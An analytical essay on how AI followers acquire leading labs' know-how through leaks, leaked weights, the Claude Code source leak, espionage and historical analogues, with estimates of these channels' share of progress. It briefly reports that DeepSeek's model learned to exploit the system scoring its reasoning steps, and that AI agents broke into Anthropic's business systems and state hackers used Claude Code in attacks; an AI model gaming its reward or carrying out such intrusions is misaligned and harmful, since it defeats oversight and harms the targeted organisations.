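On 22 November 2023, just after Sam Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive, Reuters reported that some staff thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough. The story, which RNZ republished as *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), relied on unnamed sources. One said the new model could solve some primary-school maths problems when given vast computing resources, which made researchers optimistic about what it would do later. Reuters could not verify this. Its sources also said that staff had warned the board about the discovery in a letter, but according to The Decoder's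 *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, a source told The Verge that the board never received one.

Outsiders knew little about Q* beyond its name. In reinforcement learning, Q usually stands for the reward an action is expected to bring, and A* is a classic algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network. Two days after the Reuters story, Lambert guessed that OpenAI was having a model explore a tree of possible reasoning steps and scoring them with a process reward model. He supported this sensible guess with published papers.

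OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. Lambert at first kept to a version of his theory. In December, he argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* that a lab could build such a model without tree search or scoring each step. The lab could reward correct final answers and let the model learn how to reason on its own.

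The next month DeepSeek showed that this works. During training, R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, wrote 16 answers to each question. A program checked the final answers, and the training algorithm made the model more likely to produce answers that scored above the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on a difficult American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) described Moonshot's reasoning model the same month, which also used neither tree search nor process reward models.

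DeepSeek had tried both and dropped them early on. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a single step of reasoning and to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the system that scored its steps. Tree search needed another model to guide it, and that model was hard to train. We can't tell whether the Q* story led DeepSeek to lose time on these attempts, because both ideas were already in published papers.

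The leak may still have been accurate about OpenAI's work in 2023. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, Lambert suggested that Q* was an early method that used some kind of tree search to find good chains of reasoning, and that OpenAI then developed it into o1. A follower that heard about Q* in 2023 might therefore have learned a method that OpenAI later abandoned.

DeepSeek released R1 fourteen months after the Reuters story but only four months after o1, and it had shown a preview two months after o1. This suggests that followers learned far more from OpenAI's announcement of o1 than from the leak. The announcement came with a working model and a clear statement that reinforcement learning was responsible for its abilities. The comparison is somewhat biased against the leak, because DeepSeek did not finish the base model for R1 until December 2024 and could not have released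 R1 much sooner anyway.

### Leaked weights

When a leak includes a working product, it is much easier to show that people used it, because they often publish what they build with it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks, as CyberScoop reported. One person asked Meta to add the link to LLaMA's official code page.

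Stanford researchers soon built Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, for less than $600. They kept its weights private while they discussed releasing them with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* points out the irony that careful researchers would respect Meta's terms while bad actors used the leaked copy. But the Stanford team published Alpaca's training data and code, so anyone who had downloaded LLaMA could build a similar model.

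The leak revealed little about Meta's methods, because Meta had already published a paper describing the model's design and its mixture of training data. It saved outsiders the cost of training a model, and hobbyists and small companies gained the most. But it didn't save them much time, because MosaicML released an open model as good as the smallest LLaMA two months after the leak, and in July Meta released Llama 2 with a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. OpenAI and Google already had better models, so they had no use for LLaMA's weights.

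Leaked weights can occasionally reveal how a model was made, too. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers posted a compressed copy of a Mistral model online. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak and disclosed that the company had made the model by training Meta's Llama 2 further. Competitors thus learned how Mistral had offered customers a large model so soon after its founding.

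### Anthropic's mistakes with Claude Code

In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published internal material twice within days. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company first left close to 3,000 files open to the public. One was a draft blog post about Mythos, an unreleased model larger and more capable than Anthropic's best public model and unusually dangerous in cybersecurity. Competitors learned what Anthropic was about to sell but, as far as is known, not how it had trained the model.

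The second mistake, on 31 March, exposed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The company had uploaded a new version to npm, a site where developers share software, that included a file meant for internal debugging. Anyone could use that file to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of readable code, according to TechSpot, and copies appeared online within hours. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error. It had made a similar mistake with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025.

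The code was the *harness*, the software that connects a model to files and other tools and controls what it may do with them. It did not include any model's weights. A competitor could see, for example, how Claude Code runs several tools at once if they only read files, but waits for a tool to finish if it might change something. Such details can save engineers some trial and error.

Anthropic asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove about 8,100 copies of the leaked code, then cut the list to just under a hundred, according to heise's *Claude Code Leak*. By then a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had used OpenAI's coding tool to rewrite the core of the program in another language. The rewrite, Claw-Code, received about 100,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, within days. Its developers call it independent work but acknowledge that the leak is part of its background, according to *The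 Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. It is unclear whether the rewrite infringes Anthropic's copyright. Either way, copyright does not protect the ideas behind a program, so removing copies could not stop competitors from learning how the harness worked.

It is harder to say whether other companies used what they saw. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of eight harnesses in April and July 2026, using the leaked code for Claude Code, and found that competitors had begun to imitate Claude Code openly. OpenAI's Codex had copied the names of its *hooks*, the points where users can insert their own commands. OpenHands, an open-source tool, had adopted Claude Code's plug-in format and its way of separating the fixed part of a prompt from the part that changes, which makes repeated requests cheaper.

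The timing is consistent with copying from the leak, but most of this was visible without it. Anthropic publishes the names of its hooks and the format of its plug-ins because users need them. The division of the prompt is more likely to have come from the leak, although a programmer could also have found it by looking at what Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers. Claw-Code is therefore the only well-documented case of someone building a competing product from the leak.

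The secret was probably not worth much to a large lab. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published the code of their own harnesses. Barbaste and colleagues cite a harness of roughly 100 lines that scored over 74% on a standard test of software repair, while Claude Code scored 72.7%. The two used different models, so the scores don't show which harness is better, but they suggest that a good model can do well on such a test with a very simple harness.

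## Espionage by states and rivals

A spy can target the specific information a follower lacks and go back when the first answer raises new questions, whereas a leak gives a competitor only what happened to come out. Espionage should therefore be an efficient way to take know-how from a leading lab. It is also very hard to measure, because a successful spy leaves no lawsuit or job announcement. No court has yet found that a state or rival company obtained a training method from a leading AI lab by spying. The best measurements of what espionage can achieve come from East German industry and the Soviet atomic bomb.

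### What each kind of spying can obtain

A recruited insider can supply and explain whatever her job lets her see. If the engineers who receive a stolen method can't get it to work, they can ask her what they are missing, so she can pass on some of the tacit knowledge that a file lacks. Unlike an engineer who has left the lab, she can also report new methods as they appear.

States try to recruit company employees to obtain trade secrets. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a paid talk at a university in Nanjing, then asked him for increasingly specific information about the company's jet engines. The company and the FBI soon controlled what the engineer sent, so Xu learned little. An American jury convicted Xu of attempted economic espionage in 2021. Companies have faced similar accusations. Rippling, an American payroll software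 company, sued its competitor Deel in March 2025, and a Rippling employee in Dublin then swore that Deel had paid him €5,000 a month for inside information. Deel denies wrongdoing.

A hidden recorder captures only what people say in one place. Executives talk about budgets, launch dates and which projects are going well, but nobody reads out source code or numerical settings. A follower could still learn from a recording which of ten research directions to try first, which can save months.

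A network intruder can make exact copies of documents, code, experiment logs and perhaps weights, including numbers that nobody remembers. But the intruder can't ask anyone questions, and most of a large lab's millions of messages and files are out of date or were never important. Language models can now search stolen files quickly, which probably makes bulk theft more useful than it was a few years ago.

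Model weights are large files, so a lab can make stealing them slow and easy to notice by limiting how fast data can leave its network, but this limit does not stop someone from copying a page of text.

### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023. The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

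It is unclear what the hacker did with the material. The forum posts date from around the release of GPT-4, when its design was still secret, so a competitor could have learned something valuable from them. Any advantage would have been brief, because a detailed account of GPT-4 was circulating online by July 2023. The public record of such break-ins is also incomplete, since outsiders learned of this one more than a year later, and only because two people told a newspaper.

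### The recording device, 2026

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the allegations. OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room on 30 September. Security cameras had shown Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times that month, although he had no authority to use it. The company then put a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

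Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with trade secret theft or economic espionage. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

Prosecutors have also pointed to Alfozan's Saudi connections. They say he had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October and that the Saudi government first paid for his wife's and son's tickets. After the airline cancelled their flight, a member of the Saudi military booked them another. Alfozan's lawyer replied that this man is related to the wife by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors also cited Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the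 Saudi royal family, and that the judge at first refused to release him.

The judge changed his mind on 24 November and set a bond of $1 million. The defence wrote that prosecutors had by then admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that nobody should presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited a lack of evidence of spying for the Saudi government. The trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

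OpenAI confirms that somebody hid a recorder in its offices, but there is little public evidence so far about who wanted the recordings. Prosecutors say the recorder was installed around 28 September, two days before OpenAI found it. Even if all their allegations are true, the company probably lost very little know-how this way.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic, 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, used AI agents to test Anthropic's defences. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, writes that the test was part of a programme that invites outsiders to look for and report weaknesses. The agents got in through sales, personnel and IT software that Anthropic buys from other companies. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages about Anthropic's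 advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of business systems, but said it had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring system had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the same weaknesses.

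The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral said it had looked at as little data as possible. Both have an interest in the answer, since Cathedral sells security to government agencies and investors value it at $1.4 billion, while Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. An unnamed American official worried that China might not be far behind if "a bunch of kids" could do this. It is reasonable to infer that Chinese hackers could do the same, but this isn't evidence that they have.

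Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI programming company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems an enormous problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). For an AI lab, the meeting transcripts may be the most serious loss. An intruder who can read them gets much of what hidden recorders in many rooms would pick up, without entering the building. The salaries would also help a competitor's recruiters decide whom to approach and how much to offer.

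Cathedral and the 2023 hacker both gained access to conversations, but not to weights or source code. Labs have good reason to guard weights and code most closely, but many of the ideas a follower could use immediately are in the conversations, where hundreds of people need to be able to read them.

### Two warnings

Dario Amodei made his remark about $100 million secrets at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He added that he was sure people were trying to steal them and that "they may be succeeding". He mentioned China's reputation for industrial espionage, but didn't describe any attempt on Anthropic, name a suspect or identify a stolen method. As the head of a lab, he may know of incidents he can't discuss, but the audience had only his judgement to go on.

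In the same conversation he explained DeepSeek's success without referring to theft. He said the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek was "just another data point on the cost reduction curve". He said he was worried that a Chinese company had, for the first time, matched the engineering innovations of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If he had had evidence that DeepSeek stole them, this would have been a natural time to mention it.

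In November 2025, Anthropic gave firmer evidence of Chinese spying. It reported that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, as Chowdhary notes. This shows that such groups are active and well equipped. But Anthropic did not name the targets, so the report doesn't show that the hackers were seeking AI methods.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning is longer and easier to test. After the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, where he worked, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep out Chinese spies. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He says the memo was part of the reason, which OpenAI denies. He had seen a leading lab's security first-hand, but he also had a dispute with the lab.

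In Situational Awareness he began from the estimate that better methods multiply compute efficiency by about $10^{0.5}$, or roughly three, every year. As leading labs had stopped publishing, he expected their private methods to give them an advantage over China worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. At that rate, a follower limited to algorithmic progress would need

$$\frac{\log_{10} 10}{0.5} = 2 \text{ years} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{\log_{10} 100}{0.5} = 4 \text{ years}$$

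to find equally good methods by itself. Aschenbrenner predicted that, without much better security, labs would let the key breakthroughs slip to China within 12 to 24 months.

As evidence for this, he listed attacks by hackers and spies on phones, power plants and government databases. These show that states are capable, but none involved the theft of a training method. He also cited the arrest of Linwei Ding. Ding's files described hardware, and a judge has since overturned his espionage convictions. Finally, he quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code but offered no evidence.

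Aschenbrenner's description of the labs is more convincing. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks and little compartmentalization, and that staff kept material on online services that were easy to hack. Much of this was within his own experience. But weak security doesn't prove that anything was stolen, and he presented no case in which a Chinese lab had used a stolen method.

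The 24-month period in his forecast ended in June 2026. He had named reinforcement learning and synthetic data among the likely breakthroughs, and by January 2025, seven months after he wrote, DeepSeek and Moonshot were using reinforcement learning to build reasoning models. That timing fits his forecast, but the two companies could have done this without spies, by drawing on OpenAI's announcement of o1 and published research.

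DeepSeek's failed attempts at tree search and step-by-step scoring also count against Andreessen's account. A lab with OpenAI's code would probably have skipped these experiments if OpenAI did not use either method. Chinese intelligence could have had the code and not shared it with DeepSeek, but then the theft did not help the most successful Chinese lab of the time.

### How well the labs are protected

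The standard scale for a lab's security comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defines five levels by the attackers a lab could probably stop, and describes each attacker by the people, time and money behind one operation.

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | Size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
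| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

If Amodei was right that some secrets are worth $100 million, a state could justify a $10 million operation to steal one with even a 10% chance of success:

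$$0.1 \times \$100 \text{ million} = \$10 \text{ million}.$$

A lab with such secrets would need at least SL4. A rival company would want better odds, because it would also risk a lawsuit, prosecution and the loss of its customers' trust.

Published assessments place labs well below that. According to *Situational Awareness*, Google DeepMind put itself at level 0 on a similar scale from 0 to 4 in 2024, even though Google probably had the best security of any lab. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario, gave its fictional leading lab SL2 for late that year. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its newest model's weights. It said this should stop most criminal groups but did not claim that it would stop states or sophisticated insiders, which puts it at roughly SL3 except against insiders. RAND thought that no lab could reach SL5 yet and that doing so would probably require government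 help.

These levels apply to weights, which a lab can keep on a few closely watched machines. Methods are spread across chat messages, documents and people's memories, so they are probably less secure. In October 2026, a young start-up using some AI agents gained access to Anthropic's internal messages in half a day. An attacker of roughly that size falls around the middle of RAND's scale, which suggests that those business systems were below SL3, whatever level the weights had reached.

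Aschenbrenner gave a plausible reason why labs don't do more to protect their secrets. A lab that accepts a 10% slower pace of research for better security falls behind American competitors that don't, although the country as a whole might be better off if every lab did the same. He also thought the secrets could be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms manage to keep their secrets, even though people in the business told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out a firm's advantage.

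### East German spies and West German industry

East Germany ran one of the largest programmes of industrial espionage in history. Its security service, the Stasi, kept a database of what its informants in the West delivered, which archivists decoded in the late 1990s. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the informants' reports from 1970 to 1989 to estimate the economic value of the spying to East Germany.

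They sorted the reports by the industries they concerned, using the keywords in the database. For each industry they also calculated *total factor productivity*, which is how much a country produces with a given amount of labour and capital. They could then ask whether East Germany caught up faster in the industries on which its spies had recently supplied more. In simplified form, they estimated

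$$\Delta \ln \frac{A^{W}_{st}}{A^{E}_{st}} = \beta\, I_{st} + \gamma \ln \frac{A^{W}_{st}}{A^{E}_{st}} + \mu_s + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{st}.$$

Here $A^{W}_{st}$ and $A^{E}_{st}$ are West and East German productivity in industry $s$ and year $t$, and the left-hand side is the change in the gap between them over the following years. $I_{st}$ is the inflow of information relative to the industry's size. If $\beta$ is negative, more information went with a shrinking gap. The equation also controls for influences other than spying. It includes the existing gap because industries that are far behind may catch up faster anyway, while $\mu_s$ covers lasting differences between industries and $\tau_t$ covers events that affected all of them in the same year. The last term, $\varepsilon_{st}$, is the unexplained remainder.

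Glitz and Meyersson found that $\beta$ was negative and large enough to matter. Without the espionage, they estimate, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity had been half the West German level, for example, it would otherwise have been about 43%. In an economy whose productivity grows by 2% a year, a loss of that size takes

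$$\frac{-\ln(1 - 0.133)}{\ln 1.02} \approx 7 \text{ years}$$

to make up. East Germany therefore gained something like seven years' growth from two decades of spying, and still ended far behind.

BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* reports similar results when productivity is measured as output per worker, so the finding does not depend entirely on the choice of measure. A harder problem is that the East German government chose its spies' targets. If it sent them after technology for industries that it was also about to give more money and better managers, the estimated effect of spying would include some of the effect of the money and managers. East German output figures are also unreliable, because planners set the prices.

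The 13.3% figure is also calculated with everything else held fixed. Glitz and Meyersson found signs that stolen technology replaced some of East Germany's own research. If the spying had stopped, the country might have done more of its own research and made up part of the loss.

Two of the findings probably apply to AI. First, most of the return came from relatively few high-quality items, which fits Amodei's idea of secrets that are only a few lines long. The number of thefts is therefore a poor measure of the damage, since one good report could matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. Second, the gains were particularly large in industries that were already close to the West German level, so a Chinese lab a few months behind the leaders should get much more from a stolen method than a newcomer would.

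Espionage probably helps followers in AI less than it helped East Germany. Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to East Germany, few Western engineers wanted to work there, and its own engineers could seldom travel, so it had few other ways to get the knowledge its spies supplied. An AI follower can read papers, download open weights, hire people and distil a leader's model.

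East Germany's microelectronics program shows that stealing hardware designs does not always close a technological gap. The Stasi obtained Western and Japanese chip technology on a large scale, and the government spent billions of marks on factories. In 1988 it presented a one-megabit memory chip, but Japanese companies were already selling such chips in large numbers, and East Germany never managed to mass-produce its own.

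### How much time spies saved the Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the closest thing in this field to a measurement of how much longer a rival would have taken without espionage. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the design in 1945, and at least one other Los Alamos scientist had independently supplied information about it.

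In 1951 a committee of the US Congress concluded that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that without it Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, about two to three years later than they did. Their own design, which they developed alongside the copy of the American bomb and tested successfully in 1951, supports this estimate. It was much lighter than the American bomb and considerably more powerful. Historians seldom have such evidence of what a follower would have built without copying, but it is imperfect. The designers had learned from the copy, so they might have finished later without it, but it had also taken up much of their time.

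Other historians think the spies saved less time. Soviet leaders feared that the Americans were planting false information, so they had scientists repeat many of the measurements and calculations. The slowest part of the programme was obtaining uranium and turning it into plutonium, and bomb designs could not speed that up much. According to Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, about a hundred tonnes of uranium that Soviet teams found in Germany in 1945 may have saved about a year. That is close to the lower estimates of the time saved by all the spying.

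Chinese labs are short of advanced chips, and a stolen method that doubles compute efficiency is worth as much to them as doubling their number of chips. This makes AI secrets more powerful than the bomb drawings Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union, which could not increase its supply of plutonium. A lab would still have to test a stolen method, but it could do so with small experiments in days or weeks, more easily than Soviet physicists could check a bomb design.

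The Soviet Union was four years behind, and most AI followers are now only months behind. If spying saved a follower the same proportion as it saved the Soviet programme, between 18 months and three years for an actual lag of 49 months, a lab that is now four months behind would have saved

$$4 \times \frac{18}{49} \approx 1.5 \text{ months} \quad \text{to} \quad 4 \times \frac{36}{49} \approx 3 \text{ months}.$$

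This is only a rough sense of scale, and it assumes a spy as well placed as Fuchs.

A follower would also have to keep that spy in place for a long time. American designers improved their bombs after 1945, but the Soviet Union needed only one design that worked, so Fuchs's description was still good enough four years later. A description of how OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, however, would be of little use to a lab trying to catch up in late 2026.

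## How much of followers' progress these channels explain

Nobody can measure directly how much of a follower's progress came through people, leaks and theft, because no AI lab has trained the same model twice, once with its recruits and borrowed ideas and once without. By contrast, historians can say roughly when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without spies, because its scientists also built one to their own design. For AI, an upper limit is easier to find. A follower improves by using more compute and better methods, and recruits and stolen documents mostly supply methods, so these channels can't explain more of its progress than better methods do.

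### Dividing progress between compute and methods

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use the term *effective compute* for training compute multiplied by the gains in efficiency that all labs share. With a further factor for private technique, a lab's effective compute is

$$E = C \times S \times P,$$

where $C$ is training compute, $S$ is shared progress and $P$ is private technique. A lab that uses ten times as much compute with methods that are twice as efficient has 20 times the effective compute. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

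$$\log E = \log C + \log S + \log P,$$

so each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the total.

The study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues supplies estimates of all three factors. In simplified form, their equation is

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, after a correction for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of that score. On the right, $\delta$ depends on when the model came out, $\nu$ depends on who made it, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The estimate of $\beta_c$ is 0.789, which means that ten times as much compute lifts a model from a score of 50% to about 69%. For models released after mid-2024, $\delta$ is 0.692 higher than for models released before October 2023. The amount of extra compute that would have raised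 scores equally is

$$10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5,$$

which is where the 7.5-fold figure for shared progress comes from.

Compute grew far more than that at the frontier. The best model in the first period of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of frontier models to compute. Between these two models the log-odds rose by 2.5. Extra compute was worth 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it used its compute inefficiently by OpenAI's usual standard. In terms of effective compute, and leaving out the companies' own techniques, the part due to shared progress is

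$$\frac{\log_{10} 7.5}{\log_{10} 5000 + \log_{10} 7.5} = \frac{0.875}{4.574} \approx 19\%.$$

Private technique shows up in the large differences in how efficiently developers use compute. Nvidia used its compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did. The study's coefficients imply a factor of about ten for OpenAI and seven for Alibaba's Qwen team, against 2.3 for DeepSeek. The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so imprecise that the true factor could be one, meaning no advantage over small developers. Even within the same company, after allowing for release date, the most efficient tenth of models got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth. A recruit who helped to build one of a lab's efficient models therefore may not know why the next one was less efficient.

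### Problems with the estimate

The figure of 5,000 depends on starting from Llama 2 70B, which is an odd choice because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a clearly better model, four months earlier. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4 used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, roughly 25 times as many as Llama 2 70B. Measured from GPT-4, frontier compute grew about 200-fold, and shared progress makes up 28% of the total instead of 19%. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outsider's estimate, and if it is ten times too high, the share rises to about 40%. Compute was still the main driver when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose compute they had taken from this source, but the exact percentage is sensitive to the starting model and the compute estimates.

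About 770 of the 809 models come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and these were built on only 211 base models, so most of the 809 aren't independent training runs. Many of the small developers in the comparison group had adapted a model trained by Meta or another large company. The factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek is therefore partly a comparison with developers who were already using a large company's methods.

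The company factors also include distillation. Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the study's example of a very efficient small model. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the smaller version on 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as teacher. The study's compute figure covers only the retraining, but training the larger model had taken roughly 300 times as much. Much of what looks like a secret technique here is therefore compute that the company or someone else had already spent on training a teacher.

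The main results rest on a single test. On another, a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was 11-fold and company technique mattered somewhat more. The data stop in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, because nobody had good figures for the compute these models use when they answer. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten excluded reasoning models, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute still mattered most. Labs have since got more of their improvement from post-training, where a small group with a good idea can improve a model a lot. So the study probably understates what methods contribute in 2026, and there is no comparable study of later models.

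### A worked estimate for a follower

Suppose that a follower's training compute grew 100-fold over the same period and that it took full advantage of shared progress. The 100 is an assumption, but one pair of models in the study comes close to it. DeepSeek's V3 used about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Between those two, extra compute was worth 1.5 in log-odds and shared progress 0.7. (The printed total for this pair, 2.5, doesn't match its parts. The two scores imply about 1.8.) For a 100-fold increase, the share due to shared progress is

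$$\frac{0.875}{2 + 0.875} \approx 30\%.$$

Only some of that 30% can have reached the follower through people, leaks and theft, and nobody has measured how much. The share was probably less than half, because labs published many useful methods in these years, including several of DeepSeek's, and followers worked out others for themselves. It was probably more than a tenth, because researchers often changed jobs and the leaders had stopped publishing much of their work. If so, these channels explain between 3% and 15% of the follower's progress.

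A follower may also have picked up private techniques that never became common. Suppose these made it five times as efficient. That is about the size of the gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI in the study's estimates, uncertain as they are. Methods then account for

$$\frac{0.875 + 0.699}{2 + 0.875 + 0.699} \approx 44\%$$

of its progress, and the same split gives 4% to 22%. The table adds a follower that could increase its compute only tenfold. All the inputs except the 7.5-fold figure for shared progress are assumptions.

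| Growth in compute | Private gain | Share due to methods | Share due to people, leaks and theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | None | 30% | 3–15% |
| 100-fold | Fivefold | 44% | 4–22% |
| 10-fold | None | 47% | 5–23% |
| 10-fold | Fivefold | 61% | 6–31% |

The split between a tenth and a half matters more than any other number in the table, but it has the weakest support. The columns to its left do show that a follower that increased its compute 100-fold can't owe most of its progress to stolen or borrowed methods, even if it borrowed every method it used.

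This arithmetic treats compute and methods as separate, but they partly depend on each other. A lab needs experienced engineers to keep a large cluster running, so a recruit may let it use chips that would otherwise sit idle. Famous researchers who move, such as the founders of Anthropic and Mistral, also attract investors, who then pay for chips. Counting these effects would raise the share, but nobody has a sensible way to quantify them.

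### From a percentage to months

The midpoints of the first and last periods in the study are about 1.6 years apart. A gain of 7.5 over that time works out at

$$7.5^{1/1.6} \approx 3.5$$

a year, slightly faster than RAND's estimate of three. At that pace a secret that doubles a follower's efficiency is worth nearly seven months of shared progress, instead of the seven and a half that RAND's rate gives, or less if the follower would have found the method sooner.

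The annual rate is an average of very uneven progress. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the whole gain came between the first period and the second, which ended in June 2024, with none between the second and the third. Efficiency doubled about every three and a half months during the fast stretch, so a stolen method would soon have lost its value, whereas it might have stayed useful for a year during the slow stretch. The lack of later gains may be a quirk of the data, since the study leaves out reasoning models, which were by then taking up much of the labs' effort.

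The 3% to 15% can also be expressed as time. Without the methods that came through these channels, a follower whose compute and efficiency grew at their usual pace would need between two weeks and three months to catch up (3% to 15% of 1.6 years). If it couldn't get any more chips and had only shared progress to rely on, it would need between two and ten months.

The shorter range is close to Buck's guess that inside access is worth 2.5 months, and to the 1.5 to 3 months estimated from the Soviet bomb. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the three figures measure different things and the shorter range depends on an invented split.

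### The lag in late 2026

The 93-day lag that Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 is still the best recent measurement. On that date, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368 on an index that combines many tests, and Kimi scored 337. A lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so figures taken on release days understate the usual lag. Measured that way, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

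Mozilla got a similar result using data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. Open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months in September 2026. At any given time, the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could.

How far a follower lags depends on the skill, and one that is three months behind on general tests can be much further behind in an area that matters to governments, such as cybersecurity. Barry found a lag of 6 to 7 months there. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on hacking, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

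Score gaps can also shrink simply because no model can score more than 100%. Once the leader is close to that limit, even a follower with far less compute will eventually get close too. Fogelson and colleagues prove that this happens with any measure that has a ceiling. On a measure without one, such as the length of task a model can finish, the gap may persist or grow. A lag in months is a safer figure, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the date on which a model passed a given score. It still becomes unreliable near the ceiling, where one lucky answer can shift the date by months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, add that every benchmark is specific to its era, so one set of tests can't track the gap over several years. In their view, hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the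 coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

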